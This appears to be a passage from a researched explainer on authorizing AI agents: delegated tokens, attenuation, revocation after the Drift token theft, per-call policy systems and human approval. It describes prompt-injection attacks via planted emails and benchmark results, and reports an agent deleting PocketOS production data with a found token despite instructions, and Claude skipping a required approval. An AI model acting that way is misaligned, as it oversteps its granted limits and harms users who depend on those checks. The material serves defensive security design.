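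When an employee logs in to her AI application, the application requests a signed statement from the identity provider, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. The provider can check her groups, her role and the company's rules before issuing the ID-JAG. The application then presents the ID-JAG to the outside tool's authorization server, which returns an access token. The employee sees no consent screen for the tool, and the tool's operator never handles her company password.

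Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. Anthropic built it into Claude, Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code, and the first tools to support it included Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. Anthropic also allows Claude to issue the identity assertion in place of the customer's identity provider. A tool that accepts these assertions has to trust Anthropic to identify the user correctly.

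The arrangement suits company data, which an employee may have no right to share on her own judgment. But she no longer sees a screen listing what her agent can access. The arrangement also requires an identity provider that every authorization server involved trusts. For other cases, Kasselman and colleagues describe a more general method, in which the agent exchanges its existing token for a grant that the other company's server will accept. The two servers still need some agreement to trust each other, which may not exist between a consumer's agent and an unfamiliar shop.

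### Adding a second and a third agent

Suppose the flight-booker asks a date-finder to choose the dates, and the date-finder asks a clash-checker to check particular weeks. Helper agents commonly use the parent agent's credentials, which here would give both helpers all of the flight-booker's access.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, lets a program request a new token based on a user's authority. The program sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which carries that authority, and can add an `actor_token`, which identifies the party that will use the new token. The program also specifies the audience and scope it wants. The server checks the tokens, applies its own policy and issues the new token.

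Suppose one authorization server handles every exchange, and the scope `calendar.freebusy` lets an agent see when the user is busy but not why. The flight-booker gets a token addressed to the date-finder and sends it with the job. The date-finder exchanges that token for one addressed to the clash-checker. The clash-checker then exchanges the new token for one that the calendar will accept.

| Agent presenting the token | `aud` | `scope` | Expires | Actors, most recent first |
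| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight-booker | Date-finder | `calendar.read` | 10.05 | Flight-booker |
| Date-finder | Clash-checker | `calendar.freebusy` | 9.45 | Date-finder, flight-booker |
| Clash-checker | Calendar service | `calendar.freebusy` | 9.35 | Clash-checker, date-finder, flight-booker |

The token that reaches the calendar service has one `act` claim inside another (some other claims are omitted here):

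```json
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.freebusy",
  "exp": 1796463300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://travel.example/agents/clash-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://travel.example/agents/date-finder",
      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://travel.example/agents/flight-booker"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request. Under RFC 8693, the calendar service may base its decision only on that actor and the token's top-level claims, such as the user and the scope. Earlier actors are listed for information only. So if the calendar service has blocked the date-finder, it isn't supposed to refuse the clash-checker's request because the date-finder is an earlier actor, but an investigator can see from the log that the date-finder was involved.

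The authorization server writes the list of actors, and the agents don't sign it. If the date-finder had just passed a calendar token to the clash-checker, the log would not show a third agent. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` claim.

### Keeping authority from growing

Each exchange in the example narrowed the scope or left it unchanged, and each new token expired sooner. Security engineers call this attenuation. The rule for permissions is:

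permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)

A child agent must have only permissions that its parent also has. If this is true at every step, no agent can end up with more permissions than the user granted, however long the chain.

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee attenuation. The requester proposes a scope and the authorization server decides what to grant according to its policy, so a badly configured server could give the clash-checker permission to delete meetings. The server also has to know how its scopes relate to each other, which it can't tell from their names. `calendar.freebusy` is narrower than `calendar.read` only because the calendar company defined it that way. MCP tokens and identity assertion grants also depend on server policy.

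Other schemes enforce attenuation with cryptography. One is the Macaroon, a token format that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014. It uses a keyed hash, H, which combines a secret with some text to produce a short value. Nobody can practically work back from that value to the secret. The calendar service starts with a secret key k and computes:

s₀ = H(k, identifier)

The flight-booker receives the identifier and s₀. To give the date-finder read-only access, it computes:

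s₁ = H(s₀, "read only")

It passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ secret. The date-finder can add another restriction by computing s₂ = H(s₁, "before 10.00"). The calendar service has k, so it can repeat the calculation. It accepts the token only if the result matches and the request meets every restriction. To remove "read only", the date-finder would need s₀, which it can't calculate from s₁. Agents can narrow a Macaroon without contacting any server, although the calendar service still has to interpret and enforce the restrictions.

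Somebody also has to choose the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called CAPMAS that chooses scopes by matching their meaning to the task, then uses Macaroons to carry them. The cryptography stops later agents from widening the scopes, but it would not correct the mistake if CAPMAS chose full calendar access for a job that needed only busy times.

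Agents in different organisations may not share a vocabulary of scopes. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate the limits into its own system's terms and send them back for approval. In their example, a project management agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent. The accounting agent proposes read-only access to the vendor names and total amounts in one dataset, and the user or the project agent approves. This relies on the accounting agent to translate the limits correctly and on its system to enforce them.

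Attenuation also limits each child separately. If the user allows the flight-booker to spend €500 and the flight-booker gives three helpers a limit of €500 each, every helper obeys the rule, but together they can spend €1,500. To prevent this, some part of the system has to keep a running total of their spending. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks a session's history and budget. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time.

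### Tokens for a single transaction

A request can also pass through many programs within one service. An airline's booking service may have separate programs for seats, payments and emails. If they all pass along the agent's access token, a thief who finds the token in one program's log can use it to make a different booking.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the booking service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which only its internal programs accept. The transaction token might contain a unique transaction number, the user's identity, the caller's network address and the fare, say €420. The payment program can check the amount against the token. A thief can't use the token to charge €4,200 or start another booking, and the token usually expires quickly. If the airline needs to call another company's service, it can exchange the transaction token for an access token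 for that service.

### Too many proposals

Engineers disagree about whether these standards are enough. George Fletcher told a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026 that he had asked Claude to find and sort the IETF's drafts about agents and delegation. Claude found 32 in six months, including seven on how delegation should work, and several proposals used the same abbreviation, AIP. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Fletcher wanted a more capable way to represent agents than the `sub` and `act` claims. He also wondered how many of the drafts described systems in use and how many were AI-generated.

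Rifaat, one of the group's chairs, said existing work would take priority and new drafts needed people willing to build and deploy them. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He pointed to AAuth, a newer protocol with three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman saw room for quick improvements to existing OAuth systems, but said some longer-term work could take nearly a decade because it means replacing infrastructure.

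The MCP maintainers have since chosen to build on existing work. Their November roadmap focuses on RFC 8693, the ID-JAG and a way for services to accept identities issued by other platforms, and they plan to coordinate with the OAuth and WIMSE groups. The working group that will do this was still forming. The roadmap also lists narrower authority for sub-agents as a need MCP has not yet met.

### Taking authority back

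In the example, the flight-booker loses access to the calendar at 10.05, when its token expires, unless it has a refresh token. To stop it sooner, the user can usually remove the agent in her account settings, and the authorization server then cancels the refresh token.

The access token may keep working for a while after the person revokes the agent's access. A calendar service that looks up an opaque token on every request will reject it immediately, but one that only checks a signature will accept the token until it expires. Tokens that last only a few minutes shorten this delay.

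The gap is harder to close when one agent delegates to another. RFC 8693 treats a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no firm link between the old token and the new one. When the user revokes the flight-booker's token, an authorization server can also cancel the clash-checker's, but the standard doesn't require it.

In August 2025, hundreds of organisations had to deal with the theft of OAuth tokens held by Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage site, between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens for customers' connections.

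According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The thief got in with valid tokens, not through a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims probably lies between the two, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have spoken publicly.

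It took several steps to cut off access:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. |
| 23 August | Workday, a Drift customer | Learned of the problem, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens. |
| 28 August | Google | Confirmed the theft of tokens for Drift Email, revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. |
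| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline. It came back on 16 September. |

The revocation on 20 August came twelve days after the thefts began and two days after the last date in Google's report. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but its alert gave no indication that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Workday heard about the problem three days later. Google itself had to revoke a separate set of tokens for Drift Email, which the thief had used on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

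Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing Drift's client keys. It couldn't do this for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect Drift had to cancel them at each service. Customers also had to search the exported data for passwords and keys and replace any they found, because revoking Drift's tokens didn't protect them.

Short-lived access tokens would not have stopped the thief, who also had refresh tokens, but checking where requests came from might have. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known list of network addresses, while many of the thief's requests came through the anonymity network Tor. If Salesforce customers had accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses, the Tor requests would have failed.

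Services can also use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework to tell subscribers automatically that they have ended a session, disabled a user or detected a token that may have been stolen. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a service receiving such a signal discard its stored tokens, end sessions or reduce the agent's privileges "without undue delay", though they don't give a time limit. A service that checks only signatures could then stop accepting a token before it expires, though somebody has to notice a theft before a service can send a warning about it.

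### When an agent has authority from two places

Suppose the user also has a meeting-scheduler that uses the same date-finder, and she withdraws the flight-booker's permission to use it. If the system cancels everything downstream of that permission, the date-finder will stop working for the meeting-scheduler too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose its authority only if every path from the user to that agent included the withdrawn delegation. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph, G. If reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from the user by following the arrows, then withdrawing delegation e removes authority from:

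reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal and aren't reachable after it. In the example there are none, because the path through the meeting-scheduler still leads to the date-finder and on to the clash-checker. Without the meeting-scheduler, both helpers would lose their authority, even if another company ran the clash-checker. In that case, a system that cancels only the agents in its own company's directory would miss the clash-checker.

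When a user withdraws several permissions at once, the system must remove all of them before it checks which agents are still reachable. For example, a user might withdraw both the flight-booker's and the meeting-scheduler's permission to use the date-finder. If the system processes each withdrawal separately, the date-finder will still be reachable through the other agent each time, so the system will revoke nothing.

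Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for combining agents. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 13 of these combinations, at least one agent had authority from more than one source, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. In 320 cases, cancelling everything downstream would have cut off a shared agent that another agent still authorised. VERA cut off none of them. The test shows that the software follows its own rule, but not how often shared agents occur in practice, because the runs came from workflows in the study rather than from companies' records.

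The rule assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs approval from two people. The system also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the flight-booker had passed on access to full calendar entries and the meeting-scheduler had passed on access only to busy times, the date-finder should keep access only to busy times. VERA also determines who should lose authority, but it doesn't ensure that the revocation reaches every service quickly.

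The rule is meant for withdrawing one delegation from an agent that can otherwise keep working. After a theft like the one at Drift, an agent's other delegations don't justify leaving it running. Liu and colleagues accept that when an agent's key has been compromised, it can be right to cancel all its authority, whichever delegation path it came through.

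## How are an agent's permissions limited to its task?

When a user asks an agent to book a flight in a free week, she states a goal and leaves the steps to the agent. The agent could find the free week by reading her calendar or by searching her email for invitations. Both methods might lead to the same booking, but searching her email exposes far more of her private life. She may have to grant access before anyone knows which method the agent will use.

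Zhou and Zhang argue from cases like this that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. In their example, an assistant has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If the agent picks the outside service, a system that grants exactly what that plan needs will still send data out of the company unnecessarily. They would have the agent look first for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies:

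A(π) ⊆ G

Here A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has already granted. The agent would ask for more only if it found no such plan.

Without outside limits, agents often choose tools with more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so over 30% of the time. The paper attributes this to how systems handle privilege, which they usually consider only when the agent acts, not when it plans.

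It isn't always clear which permissions are "least". For example, reading everyone's calendar and changing one person's calendar are both considerable powers, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for choosing between permissions, discards scenarios in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous, so its scores cover only the clear cases.

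### Why ordinary scopes are too coarse

Suppose a company lets its support agent refund customers up to $50. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) points out that a billing service will typically offer a scope such as `billing:write` rather than `billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd`. With `billing:write`, the agent could also refund $5,000.

The billing service could add the narrower scope, but next month the company might want a limit of $75, or refunds only for customers with an open ticket. A scope is a fixed name, so it is poorly suited to conditions like these. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a permission with structured details, such as an amount, but the billing service would have to support it.

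*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five things a system can limit: which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at a given step, which arguments it may supply (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. Scopes help mainly with the choice of tools.

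### Rules written by hand or from the request

People have long written access rules by hand, in policy languages that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues find that these languages work well for limiting access to resources, because a rule that lets an agent read a certain folder but not change it is easy to write and enforce. The languages work much less well for limiting an agent to a task, because it is hard to turn "draft a financial report" into a complete list of permitted operations. The rules also grow long, and each system needs its own version.

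South and colleagues propose keeping the resource rules but having a language model write them from plain-language instructions. In their example, the user tells the agent to work in the directories about "projectAlpha" but stay out of the financial folders. The model lists the projectAlpha directories, adds a rule blocking access to "financials2023", and shows the result to the user, who corrects and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces the approved rules.

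The user might still approve the wrong rules. If projectAlpha contains a folder called "budget", she has to check whether the ban covers it. South and colleagues expect reviewers to miss such subtle errors, especially in long policies, and warn that an attacker might use prompt injection to make the model write broader rules than the user meant. Rules also become outdated as new folders appear. South and colleagues did not test the translation step, leaving that to later work.

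Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), reduces the injection risk by limiting what the rule-writing model reads. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation, and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't read the emails or files themselves, so a malicious email can't change the rules, though it can still mislead the agent. Ordinary code checks each command the agent proposes against the rules.

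In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. Conseca forbids deleting email and allows sending it only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a `work.com` address and the subject contains "urgent". The subject requirement would block a sensible reply with the subject "Re: server down". Each rule comes with an explanation. The explanation for sending email limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule accepts any `work.com` address. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

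Conseca was tested with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a computer with ten invented users. The agent attempted 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and the results were averaged over five trials.

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
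| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test of inappropriate actions used a planted email that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in her urgent emails. This is encouraging, but one planted email is not enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

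Keeping untrusted text away from the rule-writing model also makes it harder to set the right permissions when the task depends on that text. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the model has to choose which actions to allow without reading the email.

### Permissions that fit a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates the permissions an agent needs after the agent has made a plan. The software, also called MiniScope, sits between the agent and the user's accounts and holds the real credentials. Because the agent's model is untrusted, MiniScope calculates permissions from each service's public documentation, which lists the operations that each OAuth scope allows.

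If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope treats it as broader. The names are a poor guide to this. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly`, but it allows fewer kinds of operation. More than one branch of the hierarchy covers 24 of the Calendar's 37 operations, so MiniScope needs a method for choosing between them. It treats the choice as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

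minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

For each scope v, x(v) is 1 if MiniScope grants the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. The granted scopes must cover every call in the plan.

Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A covers one of them and allows three operations in total, scope B covers the other and allows four, and scope C covers both and allows ten. MiniScope adds up the operations each scope allows and picks the lowest total, so it requests A and B (seven) rather than C (ten). This sum can mislead when scopes overlap, because it counts shared operations more than once. If A and B each allowed six operations and shared four, they would allow eight different operations between them, but their total would be 12, so MiniScope would choose C. Developers can substitute a different cost function. *Incomparable Minima* also points out that Zhu and colleagues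 don't discuss whether there is always a single best choice of scopes.

If the plan needs scopes the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts her to grant them. It then checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it to the service.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its choices with those of language models told to apply least privilege. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. For requests that involved several applications, a run took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, 4.9 with no permission system, and 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Using GPT-5 also added about six cents to the cost of each request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope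 needed the user's confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The evaluation didn't measure how often attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agent completed.

Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had permission for 50 operations but needed only 32. It could change and delete email, although its features were read-only. These figures date from December 2025, so the companies may have changed the connectors since.

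MiniScope can't restrict an agent more precisely than the scopes allow. If the user has approved an email to her team, a hidden instruction could change the recipient to a stranger, and the call would still be within the scope.

### Checking each call and its arguments

A system has to check the arguments of each tool call to catch a changed recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorize each call by default.

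*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. A rule might let the agent call `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. If no rule allows a call, the system blocks it and returns an error, so the agent can continue the task some other way.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent finds the name, the model restricts the messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the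 whole inbox to an attacker.

The model that proposes changes can read this instruction too, and it might propose allowing the agent to send email. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

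A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. A person can give that approval, or the developer can set Progent to approve or deny every expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules.

| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
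| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First set of rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed. Rules that people wrote with extra knowledge of the tools stopped all of them. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

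The 1.0% result depended on the language model writing sensible rules rather than on the solver, because Progent approved every expansion in that setting to imitate a careless user. Shi and colleagues also let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely in AgentDojo, so the test provides little evidence about limiting what an agent reads. Newer models have less to gain from the protection. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

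Approval may not be a heavy burden, as only 6% of the proposed changes expanded the agent's permissions. But writing and updating the rules requires extra calls to a language model, and Progent can't stop attacks that use only permitted tool calls. For example, a seller could still trick a shopping agent into preferring its product over equally valid choices.

### What a document is allowed to decide

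In Progent's example, the TODO email legitimately leads the agent to use more tools, while an attacker tries to do the same through another email. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems should separate using what an agent reads to inform choices within its existing permissions from using it to grant new ones.

Suppose the user lets the agent send a report to the partner company's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to send a copy to Bob too, that would be a new disclosure, which the document can't authorize. The user can also give some authority in advance, for example by telling the agent to follow her manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

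A system that restricts the form of an answer also has to check that whoever answered has the right to approve the action. For example, a system might accept only "yes" or "no" when it asks whether a draft is ready for external release. That leaves no room for hidden instructions, but a "yes" from the wrong source would still release a confidential draft. Checking approval is harder when agents summarise. If an agent shortens an approval to send a report to one person, it can drop the limit on who may receive it, so Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original source.

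*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter approach for coding agents. Its harness, CapScope, sets the maximum authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so malicious text in the project can't influence that maximum. Sub-agents can receive only part of this authority. The drawback is that an agent may discover halfway through the task that the bug it is fixing is in a part of the project it isn't allowed to change.

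### Confining the program

Checks on tool calls work only if the agent has no way around them. Many coding agents can run shell commands, and a single command can start another program that opens files and connects to the internet without making another tool call. Designers can limit this from outside the agent by using the operating system to hide certain folders or make them read-only, and a network filter to block connections to all but a few addresses. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines MCP servers, and ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests of an agent's browser.

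These controls can catch actions that a tool check misses, but they have less information about what an action does. For example, a network filter may detect a connection to the airline but be unable to distinguish a fare search from a purchase. ceLLMate can distinguish them only if it has a description of which web requests carry out a purchase.

An agent can do damage by going around its intended tools. In April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted production data at PocketOS. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, described the incident on X (as lifeof_jer) in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Auth0, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions without approval, but it found a token with enough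 access and sent a delete command straight to the API of Railway, the hosting provider.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose.

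As Abdelwahab describes them, these narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but not which operations it can perform there. Even a token for just the production project might have been able to delete that project's data. PocketOS needed the token only to manage web domains, but the token wasn't limited to those operations. Confining the agent would also have helped, because a task in staging shouldn't have needed the file that held this token.

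Auth0, which sells identity software, blames the deletion on identity systems that treat agents either as people or as conventional programs. Better identification alone would not have prevented it, because the token would have authorised the deletion regardless of the agent's identity. Auth0 also wants companies to be able to withdraw a single capability quickly, but nobody could have done that in the nine seconds the deletion took.

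A delay before the deletion took effect would have given people time to react. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same window to the API. It also recovered the data, after what Leib (2026) describes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* as 30 hours of chaos for the business.

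### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

In August 2026 Cloudflare, which sells network security and computing services, published a design that combines several of these limits. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock calls the design a reference architecture, meaning that it describes the parts of a system and what each must guarantee but leaves the technical details to whoever builds it. Silverlock reports no tests, so there are no figures for how many attacks the design stops or how many tasks agents can complete under it.

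Someone first writes a template for each kind of task, listing the operations it needs. When an agent starts a task, the system calculates a ceiling on its permissions:

ceiling = task template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ resource owner's policy

The agent may do only what all four allow. In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the team's chat channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions. The schedule starts the task, so the "user" is whoever's authority the schedule relies on.

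Suppose the template's author has also asked for customers' card numbers, and that the user can correct ledger entries and read payroll records. The ceiling then works out as follows:

| Operation | Template | User | Agent service | Resource owner | In the ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch settlement report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Read ledger A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
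| Read ledger B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Open support case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Post summary to finance channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Read card numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct a ledger entry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read payroll records | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The permission ceiling lasts ten minutes, and the agent's credential expires by the time the task ends. The harness checks every tool call, including the arguments that affect what the call can reach, and then sends exactly the request it checked. A separate network control blocks connections to unapproved destinations, so a bug in the harness doesn't by itself let the agent reach them.

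During the task, permissions can shrink but never grow. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet, and its main purpose is to stop an agent from leaking data it has read. When the settlement report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model while the system removes the agent's access to the processor and to support cases, stops any work still running under the old permissions, and closes the affected connections. The harness releases the report only after every control has confirmed the change.

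The agent can now do only three things:

{read ledger A, read ledger B, post summary}

One of the ledgers contains a malicious instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but the harness blocks the attachment. If the agent tries to contact the processor directly, the network control blocks that too. The agent can't hide the data in its summary either, because the summary can contain only a status and numerical totals. The data could still leak if an attacker took over the finance channel or if the agent found a route that the controls don't cover.

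The same rule blocks legitimate work. The template includes support cases so that the agent can deal with exceptions, but the agent loses that option before it sees any of the figures. It can't report a real discrepancy to the processor, download the report again if the first copy was incomplete, or add a sentence to the summary to explain an odd result.

Nobody can lift the restriction while the task is running, so someone has to authorise a new task. A new task that includes the protected figures starts under the same restriction, unless an authorised step has first lowered their classification. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions of this kind will block harmless activity, and would use the refusals to improve later templates.

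The design compares each permission template with the activity log. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal recurs in failed tasks, it may suggest adding a permission. A person decides whether to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be there for a rare emergency. Approved changes apply only to future tasks.

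### What a test should count

Tests of agent security usually count what agents did. Zhou and Zhang argue that they should also count the unauthorized actions that an agent could have taken. PocketOS's token could delete production data from the day somebody created it, but a test of normal runs would have found nothing wrong until an agent used it. The condition they want a system to meet is roughly:

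actions the controls allow ⊆ actions the user's policy permits

A system can give an agent more access than its task needs without any visible mistake. Suppose the user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and the system issues a token for sending any email to anyone. If the agent sends only the summary, and only to Alice, nothing looks wrong, though it could have sent a confidential file to Bob. An agent can also keep its access after it no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) argues that a system can authorize every call correctly and still not achieve least privilege over the course of a task.

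Zhou and Zhang propose test environments that give each task explicit permissions and then change the conditions, such as by withdrawing a permission or making two requests at once. The tests would separately count forbidden actions that went through, forbidden actions that the controls blocked, and permitted plans that the system wrongly refused. Progent's attack figures cover actions that agents took, while the excess permissions that Zhu and colleagues found in connectors are closer to a measure of what agents could have done.

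Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed criteria for judging these systems. They would measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks. A system that blocked everything could score well if only attacks were measured. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the rules that forbade all changes stopped the inappropriate forwarding, but the agent completed no tasks.

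## When should a person be asked to approve an action?

Limits on an agent's permissions leave some decisions open. A user may want to check the price one last time before the agent buys a ticket, or the agent may find halfway through a task that it needs access nobody gave it. In both cases the system can stop and ask her, but each question takes some of her attention, and her approval protects her only if she reads what she is approving.

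### Connecting an account, confirming an action, setting a rule

When a user connects an account to an agent, she approves the agent's access on the OAuth consent screen. There she can notice an agent she doesn't recognize, or a flight-booking agent that asks for permission to delete email. But she usually decides before the agent has a task, and the screen lists only kinds of access, so her consent to sending email covers any recipient.

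When a person confirms a single action, its details are already known. She can see, for example, that the agent is about to pay €420 for a flight on the wrong day. But she sees only one step at a time, and only what the software displays. Ten refunds of €40 may each look reasonable even if the €400 total does not. An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message may no longer be valid if the contact changes before the message is sent.

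A standing rule, such as "never delete anything", works when nobody is present and isn't affected by fatigue, as a human approver is. The task templates in Cloudflare's design are standing rules that a company writes. But whoever writes a standing rule can't foresee every case, so a rule against sending messages blocks useful replies as well as leaks. People also need to be able to change or revoke a permission after granting it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and found only six that clearly allow this.

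### Why a click in the agent's window is not authorization

Many agents pause and show an "Allow" button. Kasselman and colleagues say in their IETF draft that clicking it does not by itself authorize anything, and that an agent must not treat the click as sufficient authorization.

When a user clicks a button in an agent's interface to approve a ticket purchase, the airline receives only a request with an access token. If the token permits purchases, the agent's software could have bought the ticket without showing the button. A faulty or compromised agent could also report a click that never happened. The button is still useful inside the agent, because a sound harness can hold back a tool call until the user agrees, but an outside service can't check that this happened.

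When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found a mild case of an agent acting without the required approval. They had set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. The browser's record of the request contained `approvalRequired: false`. When asked why it hadn't sought approval, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to turn this behaviour off was to block the tool.

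Kasselman and colleagues want the approval to go through the authorization server, which can refuse the agent's request or ask the user itself. For the second option they suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation protocol. A purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent proves its identity to the authorization server and asks for permission to buy the ticket. Its request identifies the user and can include a short message for her.
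2. The server returns a reference number and an expiry time.
3. The server sends a notification to an app on the user's phone. She authenticates there, perhaps with a fingerprint, and reads the request.
4. She approves or refuses.
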